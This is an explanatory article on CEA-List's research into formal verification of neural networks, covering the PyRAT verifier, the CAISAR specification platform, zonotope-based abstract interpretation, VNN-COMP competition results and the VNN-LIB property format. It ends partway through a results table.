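# CEA-List's research on the formal verification and robustness of neural networks

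## The institute and what it means to verify a neural network

CEA-List is a French public research institute for digital systems. It is part of the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), a state body founded in 1945 that researches energy, defence, information technology and health. One group at the institute works on the formal verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network meets a stated property for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. Its main tools, the verifier PyRAT and the platform CAISAR, are meant for critical systems, where a single wrong answer can kill people or wreck equipment.

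### From C programs to neural networks

According to CEA-List's *2025 Scientific Report* (2026), Alexandre Bounouh directs the institute, which has 1,000 employees and an annual budget of more than €137 million, over 80 per cent of it from external sources. Its work on neural networks grew out of earlier work on ordinary software. With Inria, the French national institute for computer science, CEA developed Frama-C, which analyses C programs. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* describes PyRAT as applying the principle behind Frama-C to Python, the language in which most developers write their networks.

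The principle carried over to neural networks better than the software did. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) report in *CAISAR* that they tried EVA, Frama-C's analyser, on simple properties of networks. It did not scale, and a naive Python tool built only for networks soon outperformed it. The networks in question consist of long chains of arithmetic on very large matrices, without the loops and memory allocation found in C programs.

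Zakaria Chihani, a logician who came to CEA in 2015, started and leads the work on AI in the institute's software safety and security laboratory. *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* (Chihani, 2023) listed fifteen people and their tools. Augustin Lemesle, Julien Lehmann, Tristan Le Gall, Serge Durand and Jaouhar Slimi worked on PyRAT. Those working on CAISAR included Michele Alberti, François Bobot and Julien Girard-Satabin, and those working on tools that explain a network's decisions included Romain Xu-Darme.

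PyRAT dates from 2019. CAMUS, a method for specifying image tasks using simulators, followed in 2020, and CAISAR and the testing tool AIMOS followed in 2022. By late 2023 the group also had PARTICUL, which detects recurring parts of images, and was building CaBRNet, a library for explanation. PyRAT placed third in 2023 and second in 2024 at VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition for neural network verifiers. In April 2025 it won an AI safety challenge run by the French defence ministry's AI agency. That November, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) described a later version of CAISAR in *The CAISAR Platform*.

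Much of the funding is public. Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI, supported both CAISAR and AIMOS. Its founding members were nine companies, including Airbus, Renault and Thales, along with CEA, Inria and two technological research institutes, according to SystemX (2024), the research institute that led the programme until that year. SAIF ("Safe AI through Formal Methods") brings together seven French teams under Caterina Urban of Inria, with Chihani as second coordinator (SAIF, 2023). It is part of a €73 million national AI research programme. DeepGreen, which CEA leads, concerns networks that run on small embedded devices. PyRAT has also received funding from the European projects SPARTA and TRUMPET and from AINCEPTION, a European Defence Fund project.

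### What a property is

A neural network is a function N that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The most common is ReLU, defined as max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and the verification described here begins after training, when N no longer changes.

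A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. It holds if every input in X gives an output in Y:

N(X) ⊆ Y

A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A specification states the property precisely, and how hard it is to write depends on what the numbers represent.

The easy case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance that researchers have used as a benchmark since 2017. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The first, which Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) quote in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at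 most 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. An engineer can read this property, dispute it and correct it. The networks also stand in for a look-up table, which provides a complete reference, so one can require that a network's advice always be among the answers in the table.

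Nobody can do the same for "there is a pedestrian in this image". The set X would have to contain exactly the arrays of pixel values that show a pedestrian, and CEA-List's *Trusted AI* (2020) calls it impossible to describe a pedestrian mathematically. Anyone who had such a description would hardly need the network, because the network's task is to learn which images show a pedestrian.

Researchers therefore fall back on a narrower property, local robustness. Take one image x₀ and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if its answer stays the same for every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value:

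for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = argmaxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ

Here N(x)ᵢ is the score for class i, argmax picks the class with the highest score, and ‖·‖∞ is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The formula compares the network's outputs with each other, not with what the image shows, so a network that classifies a pedestrian as a tree can still be robust if it makes the same mistake on all nearby images. A proof for x₀ covers only the images near x₀, so it gives no guarantee for the next frame from the same camera.

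### Why testing is not enough, and why exact proof is costly

Local robustness is worth checking because of adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, list susceptibility to such inputs among the problems encountered in early uses of neural networks. An attack program searches for them, typically by changing the pixels slightly in the direction that most lowers the score of the right class. If it finds one, the network is not robust there. If it finds none, it may have missed one. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even if each can only stay the same, rise or fall by one fixed step, there are more than 10 to the power of 1,400 variants. In one experiment of Lemesle and colleagues, on 100 images of this size, attacks found a counterexample for 12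 and the best of PyRAT's methods proved robustness for 32. For the other 56, the attacks found no counterexample and PyRAT did not prove robustness within its limit of 100 seconds.

ReLUs make an exact answer for every input take a lot of computation. If a network had only linear steps, the question would reduce to linear programming, a standard problem with efficient methods, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. A ReLU treats negative and positive inputs differently. If its input can be either over the set X, the ReLU is unstable, and an exact analysis has to consider both cases. With 50 unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a thousand million million.

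Verification methods can prune many of these combinations, but there is good reason to think that none can prune enough of them every time. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, a result that *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) credits to Katz and colleagues. The problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, because one can translate a logical formula into a network of modest size that reaches a certain output exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such formulas quickly, which no known method can do. The opposite problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete.

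*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves both results even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer, so depth alone is enough to make the problem hard. Approximate answers are also hard to compute, because distinguishing a network whose smallest output is 0 from one whose smallest output is well above 0 remains NP-hard for these narrow networks. These results concern the worst case, and many of the networks in the benchmarks are easy to verify.

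A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always answers true or false. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. PyRAT returns one of four results: true, false with a counterexample, unknown, or timeout. Lemesle and colleagues describe it as sound, which they call "correct", and as complete for ReLU networks when it splits the problem into cases and has unlimited time.

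Soundness also depends on the arithmetic, because computers round the real numbers that the mathematics uses. PyRAT has a mode that rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction, so that the computed range always contains the real value, but it works only on an ordinary processor. Large networks need a graphics processor for speed, and the experiment on the 100 images used one, so its results do not have this guarantee.

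### Computing with sets

PyRAT avoids enumerating cases by using abstract interpretation, which computes with a simple set containing all the values a program could take, rather than with each value separately.

1. Choose a family of simple shapes and enclose the input set X in one of them.
2. For each layer, apply a rule that turns the shape around the layer's inputs into a shape around its outputs. The new shape may contain values that never occur, but it must not leave out any that do.
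3. Compare the last shape with Y. If the shape lies inside Y, then N(X) does too, and the property holds. If part of it sticks out, that part may hold real outputs or only slack, and the result is "unknown".

The simplest shapes are intervals, one for each number in the network. Adding two intervals gives [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and the ReLU of [a, b] is [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. The analysis takes about as much computation as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper. Intervals don't record where a number came from, so the bounds can be too wide. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is 0, but the interval rule gives [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. Every neuron in a layer may depend on the same inputs, so this loss of precision occurs repeatedly in a network.

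Zonotopes keep the record. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric set written as a centre plus weighted noise symbols, where each symbol stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1:

x = c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₘeₘ

Two variables that depend on the same unknown share its symbol. If x = e₁, for example, then x − x = e₁ − e₁ = 0. Zonotopes can be added and scaled exactly, so the linear part of a layer introduces no approximation error. A variable's range is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the weights on its symbols.

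The institute developed this method before it began verifying neural networks. Goubault and Putot (2009) describe it in *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, written at CEA-List, where they apply it to ordinary numerical programs. An early version was used in FLUCTUAT, an analyser for programs of industrial size. In one example, a short formula approximates the square root of a number between 1 and 2. Its true results run from 1 to 1.375, and the zonotope gives a slightly wider range, from 0.984 to 1.391.

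Lemesle and colleagues give a small case in which the shared symbols decide the outcome. Suppose the property is y₀ ≤ y₁, and the analysis of the network ends with

y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2 and y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁.

Taken separately, y₀ ranges over [−7, 3] and y₁ over [−3, 3]. These ranges overlap, so the intervals alone don't rule out y₀ being 3 while y₁ is −3. Subtracting the expression for y₁ from the one for y₀ cancels the term 2e₁ and leaves y₀ − y₁ = 2e₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0]. The difference is never positive, so the property holds. PyRAT does this automatically by adding one more linear layer to the end of the network to compute the difference.

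Imprecision enters with the unstable ReLU, whose graph has a bend that no zonotope can follow. For an input between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the usual remedy is a sloping band that contains the whole graph. Its slope is u/(u − l), its height is −ul/(u − l), and a fresh noise symbol e says where in the band the output lies. Take an input x in [−1, 3]. The slope and the height both come to 0.75, and the approximation is

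y = 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375e.

At x = −1 the band runs from −0.75 to 0, but a ReLU never returns a negative number, so the values below 0 cannot occur. For y alone, the plain interval is more precise because it gives exactly [0, 3], which is why PyRAT runs intervals alongside zonotopes and intersects the two. But if the next layer computes y − x, the true range is [0, 1]. The zonotope keeps the link between y and x and gives [−0.75, 1], while the intervals give [−3, 4].

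Ordinary programs have the same bend wherever they contain an "if". In *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) start from the fact that a zonotope cut by a condition is in general no longer a zonotope. They analysed a four-line program whose result always lies in [0, 3]. Standard shapes, including zonotopes, gave a range of [0, 102] at best. Adding the condition as a constraint on the noise symbols narrowed the range to [0, 9.72].

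In a network, the slack from one layer widens the input ranges of the next. More of the next layer's ReLUs then become unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds another band and noise symbol. The verifier can remove the slack at a ReLU by splitting its input range at 0. For x in [−1, 0] the ReLU is exactly 0, and for x in [0, 3] it is exactly x, so neither half needs a band. The verifier must then run two analyses instead of one, and each further ReLU it has to split can double the number again.

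## Proofs on benchmarks and the dispute over scale

When an analysis ends in "unknown", PyRAT can describe the sets more precisely or split the problem into smaller ones. More precise descriptions slow each analysis, and splitting multiplies the number of analyses, so the best combination depends on the network.

### Tightening the sets

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose noise symbols must also satisfy linear inequalities. For each unstable ReLU with input x and output y, PyRAT adds y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, which hold for every ReLU. These inequalities remove the part of the sloping band below the ReLU's graph, leaving a triangle.

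The drawback is that a variable's range becomes harder to compute. With a plain zonotope one adds up the weights, but with constraints the smallest value is the solution of an optimisation problem that grows with every unstable ReLU. According to Lemesle and colleagues, standard solvers have trouble with large networks and often ignore rounding errors. PyRAT uses Lagrange multipliers instead. Suppose it needs a lower bound on β + Σⱼ αⱼeⱼ, where the eⱼ are the noise symbols, and constraint k reads bₖ + Σⱼ Aₖⱼeⱼ ≥ 0. Take any multipliers λₖ ≥ 0 and subtract λₖ times the left side of each constraint. At every permitted point this takes away zero or a positive amount, so the result is never above the original quantity. Its minimum over all noise values between −1 and 1 is therefore a valid lower bound, and a formula gives it directly:

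β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|

In the earlier example of a ReLU with x in [−1, 3], the true minimum of y − x is 0, but the plain zonotope gives a lower bound of −0.75. With the constraint y − x ≥ 0, a multiplier of 0 gives −0.75, 0.5 gives −0.375 and 1 gives exactly 0. A multiplier of 2 gives −1, which is loose but still valid. PyRAT can therefore improve the multipliers by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the bound, and stop at any step. A bad multiplier loosens the bound but cannot lead PyRAT to prove a false property.

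Hybrid zonotopes add noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1, so a single set can describe both branches of a ReLU exactly. A set with m such symbols represents up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes. This representation is compact, but to compute a range from it, PyRAT must call a mixed-integer solver, whose work can grow exponentially with m.

### Splitting inputs or splitting ReLUs

When the verifier cannot decide a problem, branch and bound splits it and analyses each part. PyRAT can split the range of one input into pieces, and keep splitting until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample. It chooses which input to split with ReCIPH, a heuristic that Serge Durand and colleagues published in 2022. The output zonotope still contains the inputs' noise symbols, and their weights show how strongly each input affects the result. ReCIPH combines these weights with the width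 of each input's range and picks the input with the highest score.

Halving input ranges works when a network has only a handful of inputs. Halving each of the five inputs of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks gives 32 boxes. Halving each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving only a few values hardly helps because the output depends on many together. For images, PyRAT splits ReLUs instead. Each ReLU depends on many inputs, so fixing the sign of its input constrains them all at once, and PyRAT adds this constraint to the constrained zonotope as another inequality. It chooses which ReLU to split by estimating how much error the split would remove and how much that error affects the output. The estimate doesn't include the split's effect on later ReLUs.

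Lemesle and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of properties, using a single processor thread, plus a graphics card for the image network. The mooring-line network, which came from work with the engineering company Technip Energies, detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms. It has seven inputs and 75 hidden neurons, and its four properties cover wide input ranges. The CIFAR-100 network, used in the robustness experiment on 100 small images, has 2.5 million parameters and sorts photographs into 100 classes.

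| Method | Mooring line (4 properties) | ACAS Xu (186 properties) | CIFAR-100 (100 properties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 0 proved | 4 proved, 13 falsified | 0 proved, 12 falsified |
| Constrained zonotopes | 0 proved | 42 proved, 13 falsified | 8 proved, 12 falsified |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 proved in 94.88 s | 133 proved, 45 falsified | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 proved in 140.49 s | 138 proved, 47 falsified | 8 proved, 12 falsified |
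| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 4 proved in 95.25 s | 83 proved, 42 falsified | 32 proved, 12 falsified |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 proved in 6.28 s | 22 proved, 14 falsified | all timed out |

On ACAS Xu, splitting inputs left one property undecided, while splitting ReLUs left 61. On the images, constrained zonotopes gave eight proofs without splitting. Splitting inputs added none, while splitting ReLUs quadrupled the number. The mooring-line case shows the trade-off between precision and speed. Plain zonotopes needed 14,124 analyses for the four properties and constrained zonotopes with ReLU splitting needed 2,300, but the two took almost the same time because each constrained analysis is slower. Hybrid zonotopes were about fifteen times faster in that case, but on ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons, they decided fewer properties than constrained zonotopes without any splitting.

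### The competition record

PyRAT came third of thirteen tools at VNN-COMP in July 2026, with 1,813.6 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won with 2,344.0. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 2,278.6, and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth with 1,725.5. PyRAT had also come third in 2023 and second in 2024; *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2024 competition. In 2025 it came third with 1,228.4 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,566.9 and NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). PyRAT's score was about 78 per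 cent of the winner's in both 2025 and 2026.

A tool earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or falsifies, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add them up. The penalties decided third place in 2026. NeuralSAT solved 89 per cent of a benchmark on sentence classification but scored zero on it, because 86 further answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. It also scored zero on SoundnessBench, which tests verifiers for errors. Without the penalties it would have had about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT, which had no penalties.

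PyRAT is weaker at proving properties than at finding counterexamples. In the 2026 main track, it solved 485 fewer of the 3,373 properties than α,β-CROWN, and proofs made up 396 of the difference. Lemesle and colleagues had found nearly the same gap in the 2024 results, where PyRAT had about 500 more timeouts, 400 of them on properties that hold. They attributed the gap to PyRAT's ReLU splitting for networks with many inputs. The pattern persisted in 2026, when PyRAT solved every ACAS Xu property but only 60 per cent of the CIFAR-100 ones, compared with 80 per cent for α,β-CROWN.

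The choice of benchmarks also matters. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the main track, alone or with others. According to the published scores, those seven account for half of its lead over PyRAT. CEA-List also has ties to the competition. It and the software company MathWorks paid for the computing in 2025, and Julien Girard-Satabin is one of the 2026 report's nine authors, most of whom also entered tools. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost and publish the result files, which limits how much such ties could affect the scores.

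The most surprising entry is Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines known techniques with a fast method of splitting that runs on graphics processors. It had no penalties and beat PyRAT, which CEA-List has developed since 2019. If a leading verifier can be built that quickly with AI, a team's head start in programming matters much less than it did.

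### How far proof can scale

The top-ranked teams rely on speed. α,β-CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron, improves them by gradient ascent and runs the analyses on graphics processors. The best evidence for this approach comes from VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the most of any network in the 2026 competition. Each of its 18 properties requires the network to give the same class when parts of an image change, from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 and PyRAT proved 15.

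The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Another benchmark tests whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable, and its network has 275 parameters and six inputs. PyRAT found eight counterexamples and proved none of the 80 properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all. These properties cover whole regions of flight states, whereas a robustness property covers only inputs close to one image. A proof about a very large network may therefore establish less, and take less work, than one about a tiny network.

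Transformers, the design behind language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's two transformers for classifying images have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one of the usual normalisation steps. The two models classify only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 1/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties and PyRAT proved 70. Some networks in an image generation benchmark also contain transformers, and the largest network in that benchmark has 68 million parameters. PyRAT solved 19 of the benchmark's 21 properties, but the networks have only five inputs.

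CEA-List has tried training networks to be easier to verify. Under the Confiance.ai programme, its researchers used abstract interpretation during training, on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The networks reached 95 per cent accuracy, and PyRAT proved them locally robust to small perturbations on more than 90 per cent of the test set. Lemesle and colleagues say that industry may consider even these images small.

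A benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University had less favourable results. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent methods for making robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard network classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, and 66.0 per cent both correctly and with a proof of robustness to changes of 2/255. For changes of 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A wider network trained for the smaller changes was almost two points more accurate, but its timeouts more than doubled and its share of proved images fell to 60.3 per cent. So this training makes robustness easier to prove but reduces accuracy, and larger networks make the proofs somewhat harder again. CEA-List's result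 looks far better, but it describes the perturbations only as "small", and these percentages depend heavily on perturbation size.

Researchers at Vanderbilt University offer weaker guarantees for larger networks. Their tools NNV and n2v can use conformal prediction, which runs the network on random samples and derives a range that will contain a new output with a stated probability. The team writes, in a description included by Ladner and colleagues, that the method scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees suit random noise if the samples resemble the noise the system will meet, but they offer little protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs that sampling misses. SobolBox, a competition tool that also relies on sampling, showed this risk in 2025 when it gave 55 wrong answers, more than all the other tools combined.

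A more pessimistic view is that proof will not extend to the systems, or the properties, that matter most for AI safety. Ladner and Althoff (2026) provide evidence for this view in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, although they hope to verify whole language models one day. They worked with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Researchers interpret such models by training a simpler stand-in network at each layer, whose active neurons carry readable labels such as "pathogen". Ladner and Althoff tested whether the stand-in still matches the model when words are replaced with synonyms. They enclosed the altered inputs in a set and used a verifier to bound the largest difference between the stand-in and the model.

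At the first layer, the researchers proved that one type of stand-in stays within 1 of the model on every coordinate, about as much as the synonyms change the model's own values. The proved bound on the gap grew in later layers. The real differences found by attacks also grew, so imprecise verification was not the only cause. After the researchers retrained one stand-in with verification in mind, the bound shrank by about 90 per cent, but they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active labels that the label survives a change of synonyms.

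Ladner and Althoff state that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they built a separate set of inputs at each layer. As a result, no proof connects the sentence to the later layers. The properties also do not concern what a user would care about, such as whether the model gives dangerous advice. The competition's benchmark on sentence classification comes closer to that. It uses two small networks to detect whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human, or asking for medical advice. The proof covers only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters, which takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the sentence. The tools found counterexamples for 662 of the benchmark's 1,080 properties.

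Proof is practical today for small controllers and for narrow properties of some large image classifiers. Faster hardware and better training will extend that range, but proofs about language models also need a definition of what to prove, which is still missing.

### Whether a proof can be trusted

A verifier that scales by making mistakes does more harm than good, and its mistakes are hard to catch. The competition can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but it has no such test for a claimed proof, so it penalises a false claim only when another tool finds a counterexample.

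In 2026 the University of New South Wales's tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the two image transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images on which an attack succeeded, so it contained almost no cases that could expose a faulty verifier. ACT was penalised for ten answers on other benchmarks. The scores are not enough to determine whether its result is a real advance or an error. Brix and colleagues report a similar problem on the same benchmark in 2024, when the verifier Marabou relied on a solver that could rule out counterexamples where some were expected.

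SoundnessBench, also from the α,β-CROWN team, addresses this problem by hiding counterexamples in the networks where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that declares such a property proved must contain an error. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of only two tools to pass an earlier evaluation on it. In 2026 PyRAT again made no mistakes, but it decided only 21 of 60 properties. α,β-CROWN solved 59 and got one wrong. A tool that often answers "unknown" has fewer chances to make a mistake, so PyRAT's result is good evidence of careful design but weaker evidence that it can decide difficult properties.

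Rounding is a separate source of error. PyRAT competed on machines without a graphics processor in 2024 and 2025, but used a machine with one in 2026. Its guarantee against rounding errors does not cover proofs computed on a graphics processor. In 2025 the organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They published two rankings, one strict and one with a tolerance of a millionth. The first three places were the same in both, but with the tolerance two of PyRAT's answers counted as wrong.

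The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed environment rounds numbers, while most verifiers reason about a network that computes with exact real numbers. A proof about the ideal network may therefore not hold on the chip of a deployed system when an output is very close to violating the property.

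One way to narrow that difference is to verify a network in the number format it will use. With Airbus, CEA-List verified versions of ACAS Xu that store their numbers as 8-bit integers. Most of their matrix multiplications use integer arithmetic, and PyRAT accounts for the rounding in the remaining operations. In the longer term, the competition's organisers want the tools to back every claim of proof with a record that a separate program can check.

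## Stating what should be proved

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, even if a second program has checked every step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have put their effort into faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state properties. Its eleven authors include two CEA-List researchers, Girard-Satabin and Lemesle, as well as developers of the verifier Marabou and designers of the specification language Vehicle, so several of them build the kind of tool the paper calls for.

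They argue that a complete set of tools would need five things: a specification language with an exact meaning, a link from the network's numbers to the things they stand for, a link from the verified model to the code that runs, proofs that a separate program can check, and a way to train a network towards the specified property. No existing tool had all five, and α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, had none. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* adds that the usual benchmarks favour one narrow class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

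### The embedding gap

Engineers state properties in feet, seconds and degrees, but a network's inputs and outputs are rescaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between the property an expert states and the one a verifier checks. The first ACAS Xu property, for example, limits one score to 1,500. Subtracting about 7.52 and dividing by about 373.95 converts this limit to the network's scale, where it is roughly 3.99. The distance and the speeds need similar conversions. A pilot could spot a wrong distance in feet, but hardly anyone would notice a wrong digit in the rescaled value, and the verifier would then prove the wrong property.

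Some inputs cannot be described exactly by a range of numbers. If a network encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the exact condition is that the input equals 0 or 1. Each such "or" makes verification much slower, so people usually let the input take any value from 0 to 1. The verifier then also checks meaningless values such as 0.97 and may report a counterexample that could never occur.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide a full safety argument into three steps. Tools such as PyRAT do only the first, which is to prove a property of the network on its encoded numbers. The second is to show that this implies a property in the expert's terms, given how the system encodes inputs and decodes outputs. The third is to show that the program around the network is then safe.

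### What VNN-LIB leaves out

Most verifiers read the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, and the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. A VNN-LIB file lists conditions, and the verifier checks whether some input meets all of them. To prove that a property always holds, the user therefore has to describe a counterexample to it by hand. Local robustness for one image of a handwritten digit can be stated in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

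Version 1 of the format also allows only one network, with one input and one output. It cannot express a comparison between a network and its compressed copy, pass one network's output to another, or do arithmetic on an input before it enters the network. It can describe a wide region of inputs, as the ACAS Xu properties do, but it cannot require that any two similar inputs in that region get the same answer, because a counterexample would be a pair of inputs and the format allows only one.

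Version 2.0 removes much of this limit. Daggitt (2025) announced it on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A file can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to hidden layers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format an exact grammar and meaning, formalised in the proof assistant Agda. The user can mark two declarations as the same network, so a verifier can reuse the bounds it computes for one copy on the other. The user must also say what kind of numbers the network handles. Choosing "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, a choice that version 1 left unstated.

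The new format can still only be used to ask whether a counterexample exists. A property such as "in every situation there is some safe action" cannot be written in a VNN-LIB file, because it needs both "for every" and "there is", and the file's conditions can contain neither. The file also cannot refer to a dataset, so another program has to generate one query per image. A verifier may report that it accepts only one network, which makes the move to the new format easier but means that few tools may be able to read a given valid file. Roy and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the competition that July would include benchmarks in the new format.

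### How CAISAR rewrites a property

CAISAR, CEA-List's specification platform, translates richer properties into queries that existing verifiers accept. It extends Why3, a platform for proving ordinary programs correct, and uses its language, WhyML. The translation has four steps.

1. The user writes the property in WhyML, treating each network as a function. For ACAS Xu, the user can state the conditions in feet and feet per second, define the rescaling, apply the network, and convert the score back before comparing it with 1,500.
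2. CAISAR interprets the text. It loads the networks and datasets, computes whatever has a fixed value, and replaces a statement about a list of numbers with one statement for each number. A property of a dataset becomes a separate property for each example.
3. It looks for parts that VNN-LIB cannot express, such as a second network or a sum of two inputs, and rebuilds them as nodes in a new network graph. It then removes those parts from the formula.
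4. It saves the new graph as an ONNX file, writes the remaining conditions in the format each verifier needs, runs the verifiers and collects their answers.

Alberti and colleagues illustrate the third step with two networks. The first, nn₁, has one input, and the second, nn₂, has two. For all x₀, x₁ and ε within given bounds, the property requires

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0

CAISAR builds one network, nn₃, with x₀, x₁ and ε as its inputs. Inside it, one node adds x₁ and ε, and a copy of nn₁ processes x₁. Another node joins the two results and passes them to a copy of nn₂. A second copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a last node adds its output to that of nn₂. The property is now

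nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0

which has the form that VNN-LIB version 1 accepts: bounds on the inputs of one network and a condition on its output.

Putting everything into one graph can also make a proof possible. Suppose nn₁ doubles its input and nn₂ subtracts its second input from its first. With x₁ between 1 and 2 and ε between −0.1 and 0.1, the output of nn₁ lies in [2, 4] and x₁ + ε in [0.9, 2.1]. Verifying the pieces separately and keeping only these ranges would place the output of nn₂ in [−0.1, 3.1], which does not rule out a negative value. A verifier that analyses the whole graph with zonotopes tracks how both inputs of nn₂ depend on x₁, reduces the expression to x₁ − ε, and obtains a lower bound of 0.9.

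Roy and colleagues object to the common practice of merging networks before verification, and their two reasons also apply to nn₃. The merged graph doesn't record that it contains nn₁ twice, so a verifier cannot share bounds between the copies. The merged file is also not one of the files that the system runs, so the proof depends on the merging program too. Version 2.0 can state the same example without merging. The specification would declare nn₁ twice and nn₂ once, set the first input of nn₂ equal to one output of nn₁, and apply the bounds on ε to the difference between the second input of nn₂ and x₁.

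CAISAR's translation requires a known length for every list of numbers, and it cannot directly handle formulas that alternate "for every" and "there is". CAISAR moves only simple arithmetic into the graph. ONNX has a node for "if", but few verifiers support it. CAISAR also splits the inputs into single numbers, but verifiers work fastest on large blocks.

Vehicle, by contrast, records the size of each block of data in its types, so it can reject a mismatched image before any verifier starts. The user defines the encoding and decoding as part of the specification, and Vehicle generates the low-level queries. It can also turn the same specification into a training objective, or export it to Agda for a proof about the surrounding program. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore credited Vehicle alone with addressing the embedding gap. CAISAR's rescaling of ACAS Xu now addresses part of that gap, though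 only where simple arithmetic can express the encoding. CAISAR's advantage is that it connects to nine verification tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou, while Vehicle connects to far fewer and cannot make several work together.

### What the verifiers did with the rewritten properties

Alberti and colleagues tested the rewriting on the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network. They ran the verifiers first on the usual rescaled version of the properties, then on the version in physical units, with the conversions built into the graph. They used PyRAT, Marabou, maraboupy (Marabou's Python interface) and nnenum, another verifier for ReLU networks.

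| Verifier | Rescaled inputs | Physical units |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proved, 4 timeouts | 2 proved, 8 timeouts |
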